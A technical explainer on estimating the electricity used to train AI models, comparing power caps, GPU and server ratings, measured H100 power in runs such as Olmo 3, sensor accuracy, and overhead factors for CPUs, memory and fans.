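For a typical conventional model, a 30% cut in GPU power saves only 8% of GPU energy. The whole server uses slightly more energy, because its CPUs, memory and network cards stay on for almost a third longer. In practice, the fans would probably slow down as the GPUs cooled, which would improve the figures in the last column a little.

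These percentages are approximate. The index is an average over several caps, so a single cut of 30% may have a larger or smaller effect than the index implies. The index also depends on which caps are included. When Colangelo and colleagues left out the 300- and 400-watt runs, the scores of the 8-GPU jobs typically rose by about 11%. They measured only GPU power, in runs of about half an hour, and averaged the highest tenth of the readings to exclude pauses for testing and saving. Their power figures therefore describe a GPU under full load and are unsuitable as averages for a whole training run. No run used more than 32 GPUs, while the largest training runs use thousands and may spend more time on communication.

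An undisclosed power cap makes an outside estimate too high, because the published GPU-hours already include the slowdown. In the earlier case, 720,000 GPU-hours at an average of 630 watts came to 454 MWh. With a 30% power cut and an index of 1.27, the developer would report about 943,000 GPU-hours, and the GPUs would use 416 MWh. An outsider who multiplied the reported hours by the usual 630 watts would get 594 MWh, which is 43% too high.

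### Chip and server ratings as rough bounds

If only a run's GPU-hours and hardware are known, the chip rating gives a rough lower bound on the energy and the server rating gives a rough upper bound. For the 720,000 H100-hours in the worked case, the chip rating of 700 watts gives 504 MWh, and the server rating of 1,275 watts per GPU gives 918 MWh. The servers in that case used 680 MWh.

The lower figure uses the chip's rated power, which overstates the GPU's average draw but leaves out the rest of the server. In a busy server, the omission is usually the larger error, so the figure underestimates the server's total draw.

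This explains why recent papers describe the same rating in opposite terms. Raza and colleagues call it an upper bound, which is correct for the sustained power of the GPU alone. Krupp and colleagues call it a "theoretical lower bound", which is usually correct for the whole machine, but their measurements are weak evidence for this. Their energy and running times for one small model imply that the H100 card with a 400-watt limit averaged 585 watts. They attribute the excess to power conversion and other auxiliary parts of the card. But an excess of 46% is more than a working power limit should allow, and GPU power generally stayed below the cap in the Emerald AI runs. The tool Krupp and colleagues used may have measured other components as well or added an allowance for data-centre overhead.

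The lower bound fails when GPUs are idle or lightly loaded for much of the counted time. If the rest of the server draws 2,520 watts, an eight-GPU H100 server draws less than its chips' combined rating of 5,600 watts when the GPUs average below 385 watts each, or 55% of their rating. A tight power cap, a count of reserved hours, or long waits during reinforcement learning, as with Olmo 3, can bring the average that low. The bound is safer for the whole data centre's energy. With the illustrative overhead factors of 1.1 for the cluster and 1.2 for the building, it holds as long as the GPUs average at least about 215 watts each.

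The server rating is a dependable upper limit for the server itself, since NVIDIA describes actual use as staying below the peak for long periods, but it excludes cooling and most of the network. In the worked case, the whole data centre used 898 MWh, just under the 918 MWh limit based on the server rating. If each server had drawn 7,800 watts instead of 7,560, the total would have been 927 MWh, exceeding the limit even though the servers were running at only 76% of their rating. An upper limit for the whole site must also include overheads, which raise it to 1,212 MWh.

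Both bounds also depend on identifying the right product, since the server rating for an H100 is no ceiling for a B200.

The upper bound can be very loose for the newest racks. NVIDIA plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs on a 100-megawatt site, which allows 2.5 kilowatts per GPU for everything, including cooling. At the MaxP figure of 3.15 kilowatts per GPU, the racks alone would need 126 megawatts. The plan relies on software that moves unused power between racks and on workloads that are mostly inference. NVIDIA expects training to leave less power unused, so a training cluster would come closer to the rating.

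## The utilisation factor

A GPU's average power over a training run is usually somewhat below its rated power, and the power fraction in the energy formula accounts for this. Published estimates often call this fraction "utilisation", but engineers use the same word for at least four other quantities. All of them are percentages, and using the wrong one can cut an estimate by more than half.

### Five meanings of one word

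The table applies all five to the earlier worked case, in which a developer reserved 1,000 H100s for 40 days and used them for 720,000 GPU-hours of training. The middle three percentages are illustrative. The last column multiplies the GPUs' rated energy of 504 MWh by each percentage.

| Quantity | What it measures | Value | GPU energy it would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | Share of the cluster's servers running jobs | 82.5% | 416 MWh |
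| Reported GPU utilisation | Share of the time the GPU had any work running | 99% | 499 MWh |
| Arithmetic-unit activity | Share of the time the matrix-multiplication circuits were working | 50% | 252 MWh |
| MFU | Useful arithmetic as a share of the chip's peak rate | 40% | 202 MWh |
| Power fraction | Average power as a share of rated power | 90% | 454 MWh |

The formula should use the power fraction, because multiplying rated power by it gives average power by definition. Any other utilisation measure would give the right answer only by coincidence. Using an MFU of 40% instead makes the estimate 56% too low, and if the overhead factors are fixed, the estimated total for the data centre is too low by the same proportion.

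Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, use "utilisation" to mean occupancy, and they warn that it doesn't account for how much power the chips draw. They simulated a year of AI training at a site with about 2,840 servers, each with four H100s and two CPUs. With 20% of the servers busy on average, the chips drew 24% of their combined rated power, because idle servers still use power. With 80% busy, they drew 59%. Even with every server busy, they never drew more than about 73%. An estimate based on running hours shouldn't be multiplied by occupancy, because those hours already exclude idle servers.

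The GPU utilisation reported by monitoring tools such as NVIDIA's nvidia-smi is the percentage of time that the GPU is running at least one piece of work, even if that work uses a small part of the chip. Exchanging data with other GPUs counts as work. A GPU can therefore show close to 100% utilisation through an entire run while its power draw rises and falls by hundreds of watts.

More detailed tools measure how often particular circuits are active. The most important circuits for AI are the tensor cores, which multiply matrices. These measurements give a better idea of how hard the chip is working, but they are usually higher than MFU. For example, they include the time tensor cores spend repeating earlier calculations to save memory, which MFU doesn't count as useful work.

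Training Apertus, the Swiss model, combined low MFU with high power draw. MFU was between 20% and 33% in the main training stages of the 70-billion-parameter version. Xu and colleagues estimate that each module, which combines a GPU and a CPU, drew 560 watts under a cap of 660. Multiplying the cap by the MFU would instead give between 132 and 218 watts. They also note that the MFU figures understate how well the chips were working, because a module capped at 660 watts can't reach the peak rate in the denominator of MFU.

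The 560 watts is an assumption, so the Apertus figures alone can't prove the point. A stress test at the Rockies laboratory gives direct evidence. While solving large systems of equations, each H100 did about 42 trillion operations per second, roughly 4% of the peak rate commonly used to calculate MFU, yet drew 695 watts, or 99% of its rated power. The comparison is extreme because the test used high-precision numbers, which take much more energy per operation than the shorter numbers used in AI training. But the test still shows that there is no fixed relation between the rate of arithmetic and power.

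### Where the power goes

An idle GPU still uses some power. Small currents leak through its transistors, its memory needs constant refreshing, and some circuits stay on so the chip can respond to new work. At the Rockies laboratory, idle H100s drew 72.5 watts each, about 10% of their rated power.

Most of the rest comes from switching. Each time a circuit changes between 0 and 1, it charges or discharges a tiny capacitance. The power this takes is:

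**switching power = a × C × V² × f**

Here *a* is the share of the circuits that switch in each clock cycle, *C* is their total capacitance, *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock frequency. A faster clock generally needs a higher voltage, so power rises more steeply than speed. This is one reason a power cap slows a job by a smaller percentage than it cuts power.

Moving data also takes power. A GPU has to move the numbers for each calculation from its memory to its arithmetic units, then move the results back. When a job spends much of its time on these transfers, the arithmetic units are partly idle and MFU is low, but the memory and its connections are heavily used. When a language model answers a question, processing the question keeps the tensor cores busy and draws high power, while generating the answer one token at a time depends more on memory and draws less.

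GPUs also wait for one another during training. Each processes its share of the data, then all exchange results before starting the next step. When Vercellino and colleagues adapted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 2 to 16 servers, power fluctuated as the GPUs alternated between calculation and communication, and the fluctuations grew with the number of servers.

Saving checkpoints causes longer pauses. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of each GPU every 100 milliseconds in 1,788 fine-tuning runs. Whenever a run saved a checkpoint, calculation largely stopped and power fell to a plateau close to the level of a GPU that has a job loaded but is not calculating, which is generally higher than the level of an empty GPU. The dips were frequent because many of these runs saved a checkpoint every few steps. Pretraining runs save far less often, so checkpoints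 should reduce their average power by much less.

### The straight-line model

The simplest way to estimate GPU power at partial load is to draw a straight line between idle and peak power:

**P = idle + u × (peak − idle)**

The load *u* runs from 0 for an idle GPU to 1 for a fully loaded one. With the Rockies laboratory's 72.5 watts at idle and 696 watts under stress, the formula becomes P = 72.5 + 623.5u.

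| Load (u) | Power | Power fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5 W | 10% |
| 0.25 | 228 W | 33% |
| 0.40 | 322 W | 46% |
| 0.50 | 384 W | 55% |
| 0.75 | 540 W | 77% |
| 0.90 | 634 W | 91% |
| 1 | 696 W | 99% |

The line is exact only when a GPU is always either idle or at peak power and *u* is the share of time it spends at peak. That makes it useful for reserved hours. In the worked case, the GPUs ran jobs for 82.5% of the 40 days. If they drew 630 watts while running and 72.5 watts while idle, they averaged 532 watts. Over the 960,000 reserved hours, that comes to 511 MWh, whereas assuming 630 watts for every hour would give 605 MWh.

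The line is less reliable when *u* stands for the amount of work. Wang and colleagues found that larger models, larger batches and longer texts all raised power during fine-tuning, but by less and less as the GPU approached its limit. After that, extra work mainly made the job take longer. Vercellino and colleagues saw the same levelling-off when they used a four-GPU server to answer questions. The combined power of its GPUs and CPUs reached about 2.8 kilowatts at 25 requests per second and then stayed near that level. A straight line from idle to the highest request rate would greatly underestimate power in the middle of the range.

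The formula can also overestimate power when GPUs spend much of their time waiting. For the Olmo 3 GPUs that spent about 75% of reinforcement learning waiting, *u* is 0.25 and the formula gives 228 watts, which is 4 to 75% more than the 130 to 220 watts that Morrison and colleagues report. If the waiting GPUs drew 72.5 watts, they must have averaged about 300 to 660 watts while working, so many of them were probably well below peak power even when busy.

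The peak depends on the test. The Rockies laboratory's H100s reached 696 watts when solving systems of equations but averaged 668 watts under gpu-burn, a program designed to load a GPU as heavily as possible. The second figure is 4.5% below the rating, although the paper gives the difference as about 7%. Switching from one peak to the other changes the predicted power by at most 4%.

A much larger error comes from choosing the wrong percentage for *u*. For a GPU that draws 630 watts, entering a reported utilisation of 99% gives 690 watts, and entering an MFU of 40% gives 322 watts. The MFU result is closer than the 280 watts obtained by multiplying the rating by 40%, but it is still only about half the true figure.

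### Values that estimators assume

When estimators have no power readings, they assume a power fraction. Their choices vary widely:

| Estimate | Assumed power | Share of rating or cap |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's reports on Llama 1, 2 and 3 | Full rated power | 100% |
| López-Rauhut and colleagues, for Moshi | 0.95 × rated power | 95% |
| Krupp and colleagues, for running models | 0.9 × rated power | 90% |
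| Thomassen | 600 W of 700 W | 86% |
| Xu and colleagues, for Apertus | 560 W of 660 W | 85% |
| Raza and colleagues, typical range | 0.6 to 0.8 × rated power | 60–80% |

The evidence behind these numbers is often thin. Thomassen writes that sustained training typically draws 80 to 90% of the rating and uses a value near the middle, but cites no measurements. Krupp and colleagues base their figure on published values of 85 to 95%, but those values are for running finished models at high volume. The Apertus percentage is a share of the whole module's cap, not of a GPU's rating.

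### Power logged in real training

The best published check comes from Olmo 3, because Morrison and colleagues recorded GPU power several times a second while the models trained. They publish the energy of the whole data centre, which they calculated by multiplying GPU energy by 1.74 for other equipment and by a PUE of 1.2. Dividing by both factors and by the GPU-hours recovers the average power of each H100:

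| Work | GPU-hours | Average GPU power | Power fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 32 billion parameters | 1,120,912 | 647 W | 92% |
| Base model, 7 billion | 246,513 | 613 W | 88% |
| Instruction tuning, 7 billion | 4,169 | 534 W | 76% |
| Reasoning training, 32 billion | 96,561 | 488 W | 70% |
| Reasoning training, 7 billion | 10,046 | 406 W | 58% |
| Instruction tuning, 32 billion | 7,128 | 380 W | 54% |
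| All final runs | 1,485,329 | 628 W | 90% |

Training the base models kept the GPUs close to their rated power. Post-training used much less power per GPU, partly because GPUs spent time waiting during reinforcement learning. This has little effect on the overall average here because training the base models accounts for 92% of the final GPU-hours. A model with a longer reinforcement-learning stage could have a noticeably lower average.

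The experiments before the final runs fall in between, and work out at about 580 watts per GPU, or 83% of the rating. They took 82.2% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours but 80.9% of its GPU energy, excluding the generation of training data. An estimate for a whole project should therefore use a slightly lower power fraction than an estimate for the final pretraining run. If Kyutai's GPUs drew the same fraction of their rated power as those that developed Olmo 3, the 95% assumed for Moshi would make the energy estimate about 15% too high, although Kyutai's larger experiments may have brought its average closer to that of a final run.

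The earlier OLMo models give a similar result. In their 2025 study, Morrison and colleagues logged the power of one eight-GPU server in each run and multiplied it by the number of servers, which was as high as 128. For development of the 7-billion-parameter models, they list 269,000 GPU-hours and 196 MWh, which works out to 729 watts per GPU. This is more than an H100's rating because the 196 MWh already includes a PUE of 1.2; the carbon and water figures in the same table match it only on that basis. Without PUE, the average is 607 watts. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the carbon and water figures indicate that the listed 116 MWh excludes PUE, and the average over 191,000 GPU-hours is again 607 watts, or 87% of the rating.

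Morrison and colleagues also report that power during training fluctuated between about 15% and 85% of the hardware's maximum. Readings that never exceed 85% can't average 87%, so the range probably describes particular runs. The midpoint of such a range is a poor estimate of the average anyway, because a GPU may spend little time near the bottom.

The most often quoted energy figure for BLOOM, 433 MWh, was calculated rather than measured. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the first model of that name, lists it under "GPU power consumption". BLOOM's own paper reports 1.08 million hours on A100 GPUs. Dividing the energy by the hours gives 400 watts, the rating of the A100 modules. Whoever calculated the figure evidently multiplied the hours by the rating, which assumes a power fraction of 100%, so it can't be used to test whether the GPUs drew their rated power.

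Some recent measurements are well below those from Olmo. When Vercellino and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 16 servers, the GPUs and CPUs together drew between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, or 21 to 85% of their combined rating of 56 kilowatts. Power fell and rose sharply during the regular tests of image quality, which took up a large part of these short runs. In the laboratory's simulation, which combined this job with the Llama fine-tuning, busy servers averaged roughly 71% of the chips' combined rating.

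Those percentages include CPUs, so they aren't directly comparable with Olmo's. The jobs were also less demanding. For the Llama benchmark, the team kept the standard setting of one training example per GPU at a time and moved part of the model's data to CPU memory. A developer spending millions on a pretraining run has strong reasons to choose settings that keep the GPUs busier.

The evidence best supports a power fraction of about 0.9 for pretraining on H100s. Using Raza and colleagues' range of 60 to 80% would underestimate the GPU energy of the larger Olmo base model by 13 to 35%, though that range fits several kinds of post-training and may fit small or poorly tuned jobs. The evidence for 0.9 comes mostly from one developer and one generation of chips. The earlier OLMo runs used at most 1,024 GPUs at once, and the fraction could be lower in runs with tens of thousands of GPUs, where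 communication and failures take up more of the time.

### How software reads GPU power

Almost all of these measurements depend on sensors that NVIDIA builds into its GPUs. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an external measuring device, NVIDIA has included them since its Kepler generation, starting with the Tesla K20. Software reads them through NVIDIA's NVML library or the nvidia-smi command. To calculate energy, the software multiplies each power reading by the time since the previous one and adds up the results.

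Many tools take their GPU readings from the same NVIDIA library, including CodeCarbon and CarbonTracker, which estimate the energy and emissions of computing jobs, and WattAMeter, the tool used at the Rockies laboratory. Two of them may therefore agree only because they share the same sensor error. Morrison and colleagues checked CodeCarbon against the power logs from their own GPUs. This is a useful test of the software, but probably not an independent test of the sensor.

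The sensor does not measure power continuously. *PowerSensor3* notes that manufacturers' tools typically return an average over a short period. NVIDIA added instantaneous readings in a driver update in May 2023. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs with small programs that drew power in a known pattern, and compared the built-in sensor with an external power meter. On the A100 and H100, it found that the sensor covered only about 25% of the running time, so the reading misses what the chip does in the other 75%. Changing how the readings were taken and processed reduced the error in measured energy by 35% on average and by up to 65% in the test cases.

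These gaps are a serious problem for a calculation that lasts a fraction of a second, so some researchers repeat it thousands of times to collect enough readings. Over weeks of training, the missed moments should largely average out, unless the training steps happen to be synchronised with the sensor's readings.

A calibration error does not average out in the same way, because a sensor that reads 3% too high does so for the whole run. Vercellino and colleagues cite NVIDIA documentation that suggests an error of up to 5% in either direction, and a later study that supports this figure. For the larger Olmo base model, a 5% error would put the true average between about 615 and 680 watts, or 88 to 97% of the rating. The 95% that López-Rauhut and colleagues assumed for Moshi is within that range. With thousands of GPUs, errors that vary between sensors would partly cancel, but a shared bias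 would remain. Logging a single server, as in the earlier OLMo runs, leaves only eight sensors to average over and requires assuming that the other servers behaved the same way.

### Tests against external meters

Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, compared CodeCarbon's energy estimates with readings from an ordinary energy meter plugged in between the wall socket and a workstation with one NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card. A camera photographed the meter's display before and after each experiment, and software read the numbers. Fischer ran 30 image classifiers for two minutes each and 20 language models for 15 minutes each, and repeated every experiment three times.

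In Fischer's main comparison, CodeCarbon's estimates were always too low, by up to about 40% and often by more than 100 watts. Most of that gap probably comes from power that the wall meter recorded but CodeCarbon can't read, such as power supply losses and the draw of the fans and motherboard, rather than from inaccuracy in the GPU sensor. An estimator who raised a CodeCarbon result to correct for this gap, and then applied a server overhead factor, would count that power twice.

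Fischer also tested the online calculator by Lacoste and colleagues, which takes the simpler approach of assuming constant power. Its estimates were too high for the smallest models and too low for the largest, again by up to about 40%. Part of the shortfall arose because the calculator used 300 watts for the RTX 4090, which NVIDIA rates at 450. The whole workstation averaged 534 watts with the most demanding language model.

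Both results come from one desktop machine running trained models, so the 40% shouldn't be applied to an eight-GPU training server, where the GPUs account for a larger share of the power. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) compares CodeCarbon with an external meter during training. Their readings rose and fell together, and in an example run the difference between them stayed roughly constant. Someone with access to the machine could measure that difference in a short test and add it to later readings.

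Software can also overstate a GPU's power draw. Krupp and colleagues' CarbonTracker readings, which implied 585 watts for a 400-watt H100 card, also imply 758 watts for the 700-watt module. That is 8% above the module's rating, more than the sensor error that NVIDIA's documentation suggests, so dividing such a reading by the rating would not give a valid power fraction.

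## CPUs, memory, fans and other server parts

The parts of a DGX H100 other than its GPUs account for 4.6 of the server's rated 10.2 kilowatts. Some estimators add up this power part by part. Others subtract the known parts' power from the server's rating, or multiply GPU power by a fixed factor.

### Adding up the parts

A DGX H100 has two CPUs rated at 350 watts each. The usual estimate multiplies that rating by CPU utilisation, the share of time the processor's cores are busy. López-Rauhut and colleagues used 5% for Moshi, based on what Kyutai's researchers had observed during training. That gives 35 watts for both CPUs, which is probably too low because a CPU, like a GPU, still draws power when idle.

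CodeCarbon reads energy counters built into the CPU when it has access to them. Otherwise it falls back on one of two formulas, depending on whether the user wants to track the whole machine or a single program:

**whole machine: power = rating × (0.1 + 0.9 × load³)**

**single program: power = rating × load**

At 5% load, the first formula, for the whole machine, gives 70 watts for the two CPUs, and the second, for a single program, gives 35. At 50% load, the first gives 149 watts and the second gives 350. CodeCarbon's *Methodology* acknowledges that neither curve was fitted to measurements. When the usage factor is unknown, Green Algorithms assumes full use, which gives 700 watts for the same CPUs.

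The methods differ even more on memory. CodeCarbon assigns 5 watts to each of the first four modules (the removable memory boards), 4.5 to each of the next four, 4 to each of the next eight and 3.5 to each one beyond that. The DGX H100 has 32 modules of 64 gigabytes, so its memory comes to 20 + 18 + 32 + 56 = 126 watts. Green Algorithms instead uses 0.3725 watts per gigabyte.

| Rule | Memory power for 2 TB (2,048 GB) |
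|---|---|
| CodeCarbon, with the actual 32 modules | 126 W |
| CodeCarbon, with its automatic guess of 16 modules | 70 W |
| CodeCarbon before version 3, at 0.375 W per GB | up to 768 W |
| Green Algorithms | 763 W |

The automatic estimate is low because CodeCarbon can't normally detect how many memory modules a machine has, and assumes that large servers use 128-gigabyte modules. CodeCarbon and Green Algorithms once used almost the same rate per gigabyte. Their estimates could still differ because Green Algorithms counted all the memory available to a job, while CodeCarbon counted only the memory in use, according to the review *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models*.

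Neither current rule is well supported for a modern AI server. Lannelongue and colleagues took their rate from experiments, which also showed that memory draws most of its power simply by being switched on, whatever the workload. But at their rate, a 64-gigabyte module would draw 24 watts, and a module with twice the capacity would draw twice the power. CodeCarbon's developers changed their rule for that reason, but they have no measurements to support the 5 watts or the reductions for additional modules. The true figure for a DGX H100 probably lies between the two results. In the earlier example of 125 servers running for 720 hours, the difference of 637 watts per server adds up to 57 MWh, or about 8% of the servers' energy.

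Both tools leave out the remaining parts. Omitting the drives makes little difference, since Lannelongue and colleagues put storage at 0.001 watts per gigabyte, or about 35 watts for the ten drives in a DGX H100. Fans, network cards and internal switches draw far more, but manufacturers seldom publish a power figure for each.

### Subtracting from the server's rating

López-Rauhut and colleagues fill this gap by subtraction. They start from the server's rated maximum and take away the rated power of the GPUs and CPUs and the estimated power of the memory:

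**10,200 − 5,600 − 700 − 126 = 3,774 watts**

They assign this residual to all the other parts and treat it as constant during training. NVIDIA's specification of the DGX H100 lists most of what it has to cover:

- the fans, which push 1,105 cubic feet of air through the case per minute at 80% of full speed
- eight InfiniBand cards for traffic between servers and two Ethernet cards for storage and management
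- four NVSwitch chips, which connect the GPUs to one another
- ten drives, the motherboard and a small management computer
- conversion losses in the six power supplies

The residual also contains a design margin, because manufacturers set the maximum high enough to cover all the parts being under heavy load at once in a warm room, which rarely happens. Subtraction can't separate this margin from real consumption, so the method counts it as electricity used.

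*Cooling Matters* (2025) compared two servers with eight H100s each, one air-cooled and one liquid-cooled. Under a GPU stress test, the air-cooled server averaged 8.16 kilowatts and the liquid-cooled one 6.99. Most of the 1.17-kilowatt difference probably comes from the fans, although the GPUs in the liquid-cooled server also ran up to 30 degrees cooler, and cooler chips leak less current. If a DGX H100's fans draw a similar amount and its power supplies lose 5% of their input, the fans, losses and drives together account for about 1.7 kilowatts of the residual. The other 2 kilowatts would have to come from the network cards, the switch chips, the motherboard and the margin.

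The same measurements suggest that the residual is not constant. When both servers were idle, the gap between them shrank to 0.39 kilowatts, as expected if the fans had slowed. The whole air-cooled server, including its GPUs, then drew 2.17 kilowatts, well below the 3.9 kilowatts that the Moshi method assigns to memory and other parts at all times. A constant is more reasonable for long training runs near full load, but its size is still doubtful because even under stress the air-cooled server stayed 2 kilowatts below the DGX H100's rating.

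The residual makes up a large part of the Moshi estimate:

| Part of the server | At full rating | In the Moshi estimate | Share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs | 5,600 W | 5,320 W | 57.5% |
| Two CPUs | 700 W | 35 W | 0.4% |
| Memory | 126 W | 126 W | 1.4% |
| Everything else | 3,774 W | 3,774 W | 40.8% |
| Whole server | 10,200 W | 9,255 W | 100% |

The estimate gets two fifths of the server's power from one subtraction. The memory rule doesn't affect the total. With the Green Algorithms figure of 763 watts for memory, the residual would fall to 3,137 watts and the server would still draw 9,255 watts. The CPU assumption does affect the total, because the method subtracts the CPUs at full rating and adds them back at 5%.

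Any error in the server's rating changes the residual by the same number of watts. NVIDIA's specification may contain such an error, since it lists a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts but a heat output of 38,557 BTU per hour, which is 11.3 kilowatts. A server can't steadily give off more heat than the electricity it takes in, so the two figures must come from different assumptions or different versions of the design. Using 11.3 kilowatts would raise the rating by 11% and the residual by 29%, to about 4,870 watts.

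### Multiplying GPU power by one factor

Many estimators use a single server overhead factor instead of estimating each part separately. Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses 1.82 for GPU clusters, the rated power of a DGX H100 server divided by that of its GPUs (10,200 W ÷ 5,600 W). It describes the factor as covering CPUs, network switches and storage, but the server's rating excludes switches and drives outside its case.

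*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper that accompanies Epoch AI's data, cites the same DGX H100 specifications but uses a ratio of 2.03. That implies a server drawing about 11.4 kilowatts, which is close to NVIDIA's heat figure, so the ratio may be based on that figure.

For the newer GB200 systems, Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.53, calculated from the specifications of a rack with 72 GPUs. Two numbers reproduce it: 132 kilowatts for the rack and 1,200 watts for each GPU. The first appears in a datasheet from Supermicro, a server maker, and the second in an article by FiberMall, which sells networking equipment. Other published figures for the rack would give other factors:

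| Source of the rack's power | Power | Factor at 1,200 W per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's hardware guide | about 120 kW | 1.39 |
| Patel and colleagues, including conversion losses | 123.6 kW | 1.43 |
| Supermicro, operating range | 125–135 kW | 1.45–1.56 |
| Supermicro, power supplies | 132 kW | 1.53 |

The guide is NVIDIA's *Hardware* page for the DGX GB200. The 123.6-kilowatt figure comes from *GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The 132 kilowatts may be the rack's supply capacity rather than its power use, because four of its eight 33-kilowatt power shelves are in reserve and the other four can deliver exactly 132 kilowatts. If Epoch AI used the 132-kilowatt figure, its factor is probably somewhat high.

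The fall from 1.82 to 1.53 comes mostly from the increase in the GPU's rating from 700 to 1,200 watts. The combined rating of the other parts has barely changed. It is 575 watts per GPU in a DGX H100, and in a GB200 rack it is 633 watts per GPU using the 132-kilowatt figure or 517 using Patel and colleagues' figure.

The power per GPU for other server parts would have risen without the new rack design. NVIDIA's air-cooled DGX B200, which has GPUs of the same generation, is rated at 14.3 kilowatts for eight 1,000-watt GPUs. That leaves nearly 790 watts per GPU for other parts. The server's rated power is therefore 1.79 times that of its GPUs, a factor almost as high as for the H100.

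One difference is that liquid in the GB200 rack flows through metal plates attached to the CPUs and GPUs, so the fans cool only components such as drives and network equipment. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, notes that liquid cooling lowers fan power and so gives GPUs a larger share of the server's power. The GB200 also places one CPU and two GPUs on a single board, which removes the need for the extra switch chips that sit between CPUs and GPUs in H100 servers. The chips that link all 72 GPUs sit in nine separate trays and connect through copper cables. NVIDIA estimates that using optical links instead would have added about 20 kilowatts per rack, and Patel and colleagues checked this with their own calculation. With rack power taken as 132 kilowatts, that would have raised the factor to 1.76.

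Patel and colleagues put each two-GPU board at 2,700 watts, which leaves 300 watts for the CPU and the board's other components. A tray with two boards has a maximum of 6.3 kilowatts, so its drives, eight fans and other parts account for about 900 watts. The 18 trays add up to 113.4 kilowatts, and the rack's remaining 10.2 kilowatts go mainly to the switch trays and conversion losses.

A factor is valid only with the GPU rating used to calculate it. Multiplying 1.53 by the 1,000-watt rating of a B200 in an ordinary server gives 1,530 watts per GPU, but the DGX B200's rating works out to about 1,790. Estimators also can't assume that the factor will keep falling. NVIDIA's figures for the newer Vera Rubin system, 227 kilowatts for the rack and 1,800 watts for each GPU, would give 1.75 if both describe the same power setting.

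In its current work on large data centres, Epoch AI calculates a separate factor for each type of NVIDIA server. For other companies' chips, such as Google's and Amazon's, Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 1.74, which combines the server factor for NVIDIA's GB200 rack with an allowance for equipment outside the servers.

### Combining a rated factor with measured GPU power

The factors 1.82 and 1.53 are ratios of one maximum to another, so they suit estimates of peak power. Multiplying a measured average by either one introduces two errors, which can partly cancel.

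A fixed factor causes two errors. It lowers the estimated power of all the other parts whenever GPU power falls, as in the earlier worked case. It also includes the server's design margin, so it starts too high. The table shows the result for an eight-GPU H100 server. The third column keeps the other parts at their full combined rating of 4,600 watts, and the last uses the 2,520 watts from the worked case.

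| Average per GPU | 1.82 × GPU power | GPUs + 4,600 W | GPUs + 2,520 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 W | 10,200 W | 10,200 W | 8,120 W |
| 630 W | 9,180 W | 9,640 W | 7,560 W |
| 420 W | 6,120 W | 7,960 W | 5,880 W |

Multiplying the worked case's 454 MWh of GPU energy by 1.82 gives 826 MWh for the servers, 21% more than the 680 MWh they used. Assuming 420 watts per GPU would make the result only 4% too high, because the underestimate of GPU power would nearly offset the overestimate from the factor. For idle servers, the factor gives too low an estimate. Eight H100s at the idle power of 72.5 watts measured at the Rockies laboratory draw 580 watts. Multiplying that by 1.82 gives 1.06 kilowatts, less than half of the 2.17 kilowatts that the idle air-cooled server drew in *Cooling Matters*.

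Someone with GPU power readings will usually get a better estimate by adding a fixed number of watts for the other parts, or by using a factor measured on a similar server at a similar load. Newkirk and colleagues avoided using a ratio by fitting a statistical model to the measured power of whole H100 servers during training. They found that image-recognition networks and transformers, the design behind most language models, produce different power patterns.

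The factor of 1.74 that Morrison and colleagues applied to their GPU readings for Olmo 3 may be an example of the mismatch. It equals Epoch AI's combined factor for the GB200, but the Olmo 3 models were trained on H100s. If they took the factor from Epoch AI, they combined the measured power of one GPU generation with the rated overhead of the next.

### When CPUs matter

In the part-by-part estimate for Moshi, the CPUs use 0.4% of server power. During language-model training, the GPUs do nearly all the arithmetic, while the CPUs load batches of text, send instructions to the GPUs and write checkpoints. A DGX H100 has 112 CPU cores, so 5% utilisation means the equivalent of fewer than six busy cores.

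A large error in the CPU estimate would have a limited effect on the total. If both CPUs ran at their combined maximum of 700 watts instead of 35, the Moshi server would draw 9,920 watts rather than 9,255, an increase of 7%. A rough CPU estimate is therefore reasonable for ordinary language-model training, though 70 watts is a safer guess than 35 because it allows for idle power.

The assumption is weaker for jobs that pass a lot of data through the CPU. A training program may have to decode video or alter images before the GPUs can use them, or it may keep part of the model in the CPU's memory. If the CPUs can't keep up, the GPUs wait and draw less power, which raises the CPUs' share further. With the CPUs at full power and the GPUs averaging half their rating, the CPUs would draw a quarter as much power as the GPUs, compared with less than 1% as much in the Moshi estimate.

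Recommendation systems, which choose the posts or products a person sees, are the clearest case of AI systems that need more CPUs per GPU. They keep tables of numbers describing users and items, often too large for GPU memory, and use CPUs to process data before and after the main calculation. Patel and colleagues expected Meta to buy a version of the GB200 for its largest recommendation systems with one CPU for every GPU instead of one for every two. If each CPU and its share of the board are rated at 300 watts, this raises their rated power from 150 to 300 watts per GPU.

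Older rules of thumb also give CPUs and memory a large role. The review of carbon-footprint tools cites a split of about 70% for GPUs, 15% for CPUs and 10% for memory. For a server whose GPUs draw 5,040 watts, this split gives a total of 7,200 watts, close to the 7,560 in the worked case. But it assigns 1,080 watts to CPUs with a combined rating of 700. The total is plausible only because the excess for CPUs and memory makes up for the low share, just 5%, left for fans, network cards and switches.

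Google has published measured shares of energy use for serving (running finished models for users) rather than training. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers text prompts to the company's Gemini assistant. For the median prompt in May 2025, the AI chips used 58% of the energy, CPUs and memory 25%, idle machines held in reserve 10%, and cooling and other building overheads 8%.

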